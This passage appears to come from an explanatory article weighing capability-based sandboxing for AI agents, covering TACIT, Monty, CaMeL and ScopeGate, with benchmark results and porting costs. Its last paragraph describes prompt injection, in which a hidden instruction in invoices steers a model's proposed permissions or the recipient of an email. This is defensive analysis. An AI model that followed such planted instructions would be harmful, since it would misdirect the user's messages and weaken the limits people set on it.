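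For short programs that connect tools, the evidence supports this. Odersky and colleagues compared agents that wrote Scala for TACIT with agents that called tools in the usual way. On simulated customer service tasks, three models did slightly better with TACIT, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. Scala's capability tracking is too new to appear often in the models' training data, but the compiler rejected at most 8% of their programs, and the models usually corrected the error at the first attempt. By contrast, one of the seven experienced developers in the 2025 seccomp trial failed to produce a working filter.

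Missing features also matter less to a model than to a human programmer. In a Hacker News discussion of Monty, one commenter argues that it hardly matters if Monty lacks classes, a common way to organize Python programs, because a model will read the error message and rewrite its code. Another replies that many such small obstacles still reduce the quality of the work. TACIT's results suggest that this reduction is small when the tasks are simple.

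The case is weaker for the tools themselves. TACIT's shared library took about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each new area of work needed a few hundred more to describe its tools. For CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of what every tool returns. This one-time work is modest, and agents could probably do much of it, but it produces only a wrapper around the tool. The program behind the wrapper keeps its ambient authority unless someone confines it separately or converts it. Microsoft calls porting existing applications the biggest barrier to adopting WebAssembly components.

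TACIT's results were also less favourable for repairing existing software than for customer service. On 300 real programming problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 125 through TACIT and 130 with its usual tools. The difference could be due to chance, but Odersky and colleagues suspect that such work relies on ways of using the shell that are harder to express in TACIT. An agent fixing a C program still needs the C compiler, even if it writes Scala easily.

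Someone also still has to decide what authority an agent gets, such as permission to write to Tom and nobody else. A model could propose this, but if it has already read the invoices, the hidden instruction could influence the proposal. Mellafe Zuvic therefore insists that no part of ScopeGate's policy may come from a model. CaMeL's planning model can choose the recipient more safely because it reads only Maria's request. But if she asked it to "send this to whoever handles the account", it would have to take the name from data that an attacker may have written.
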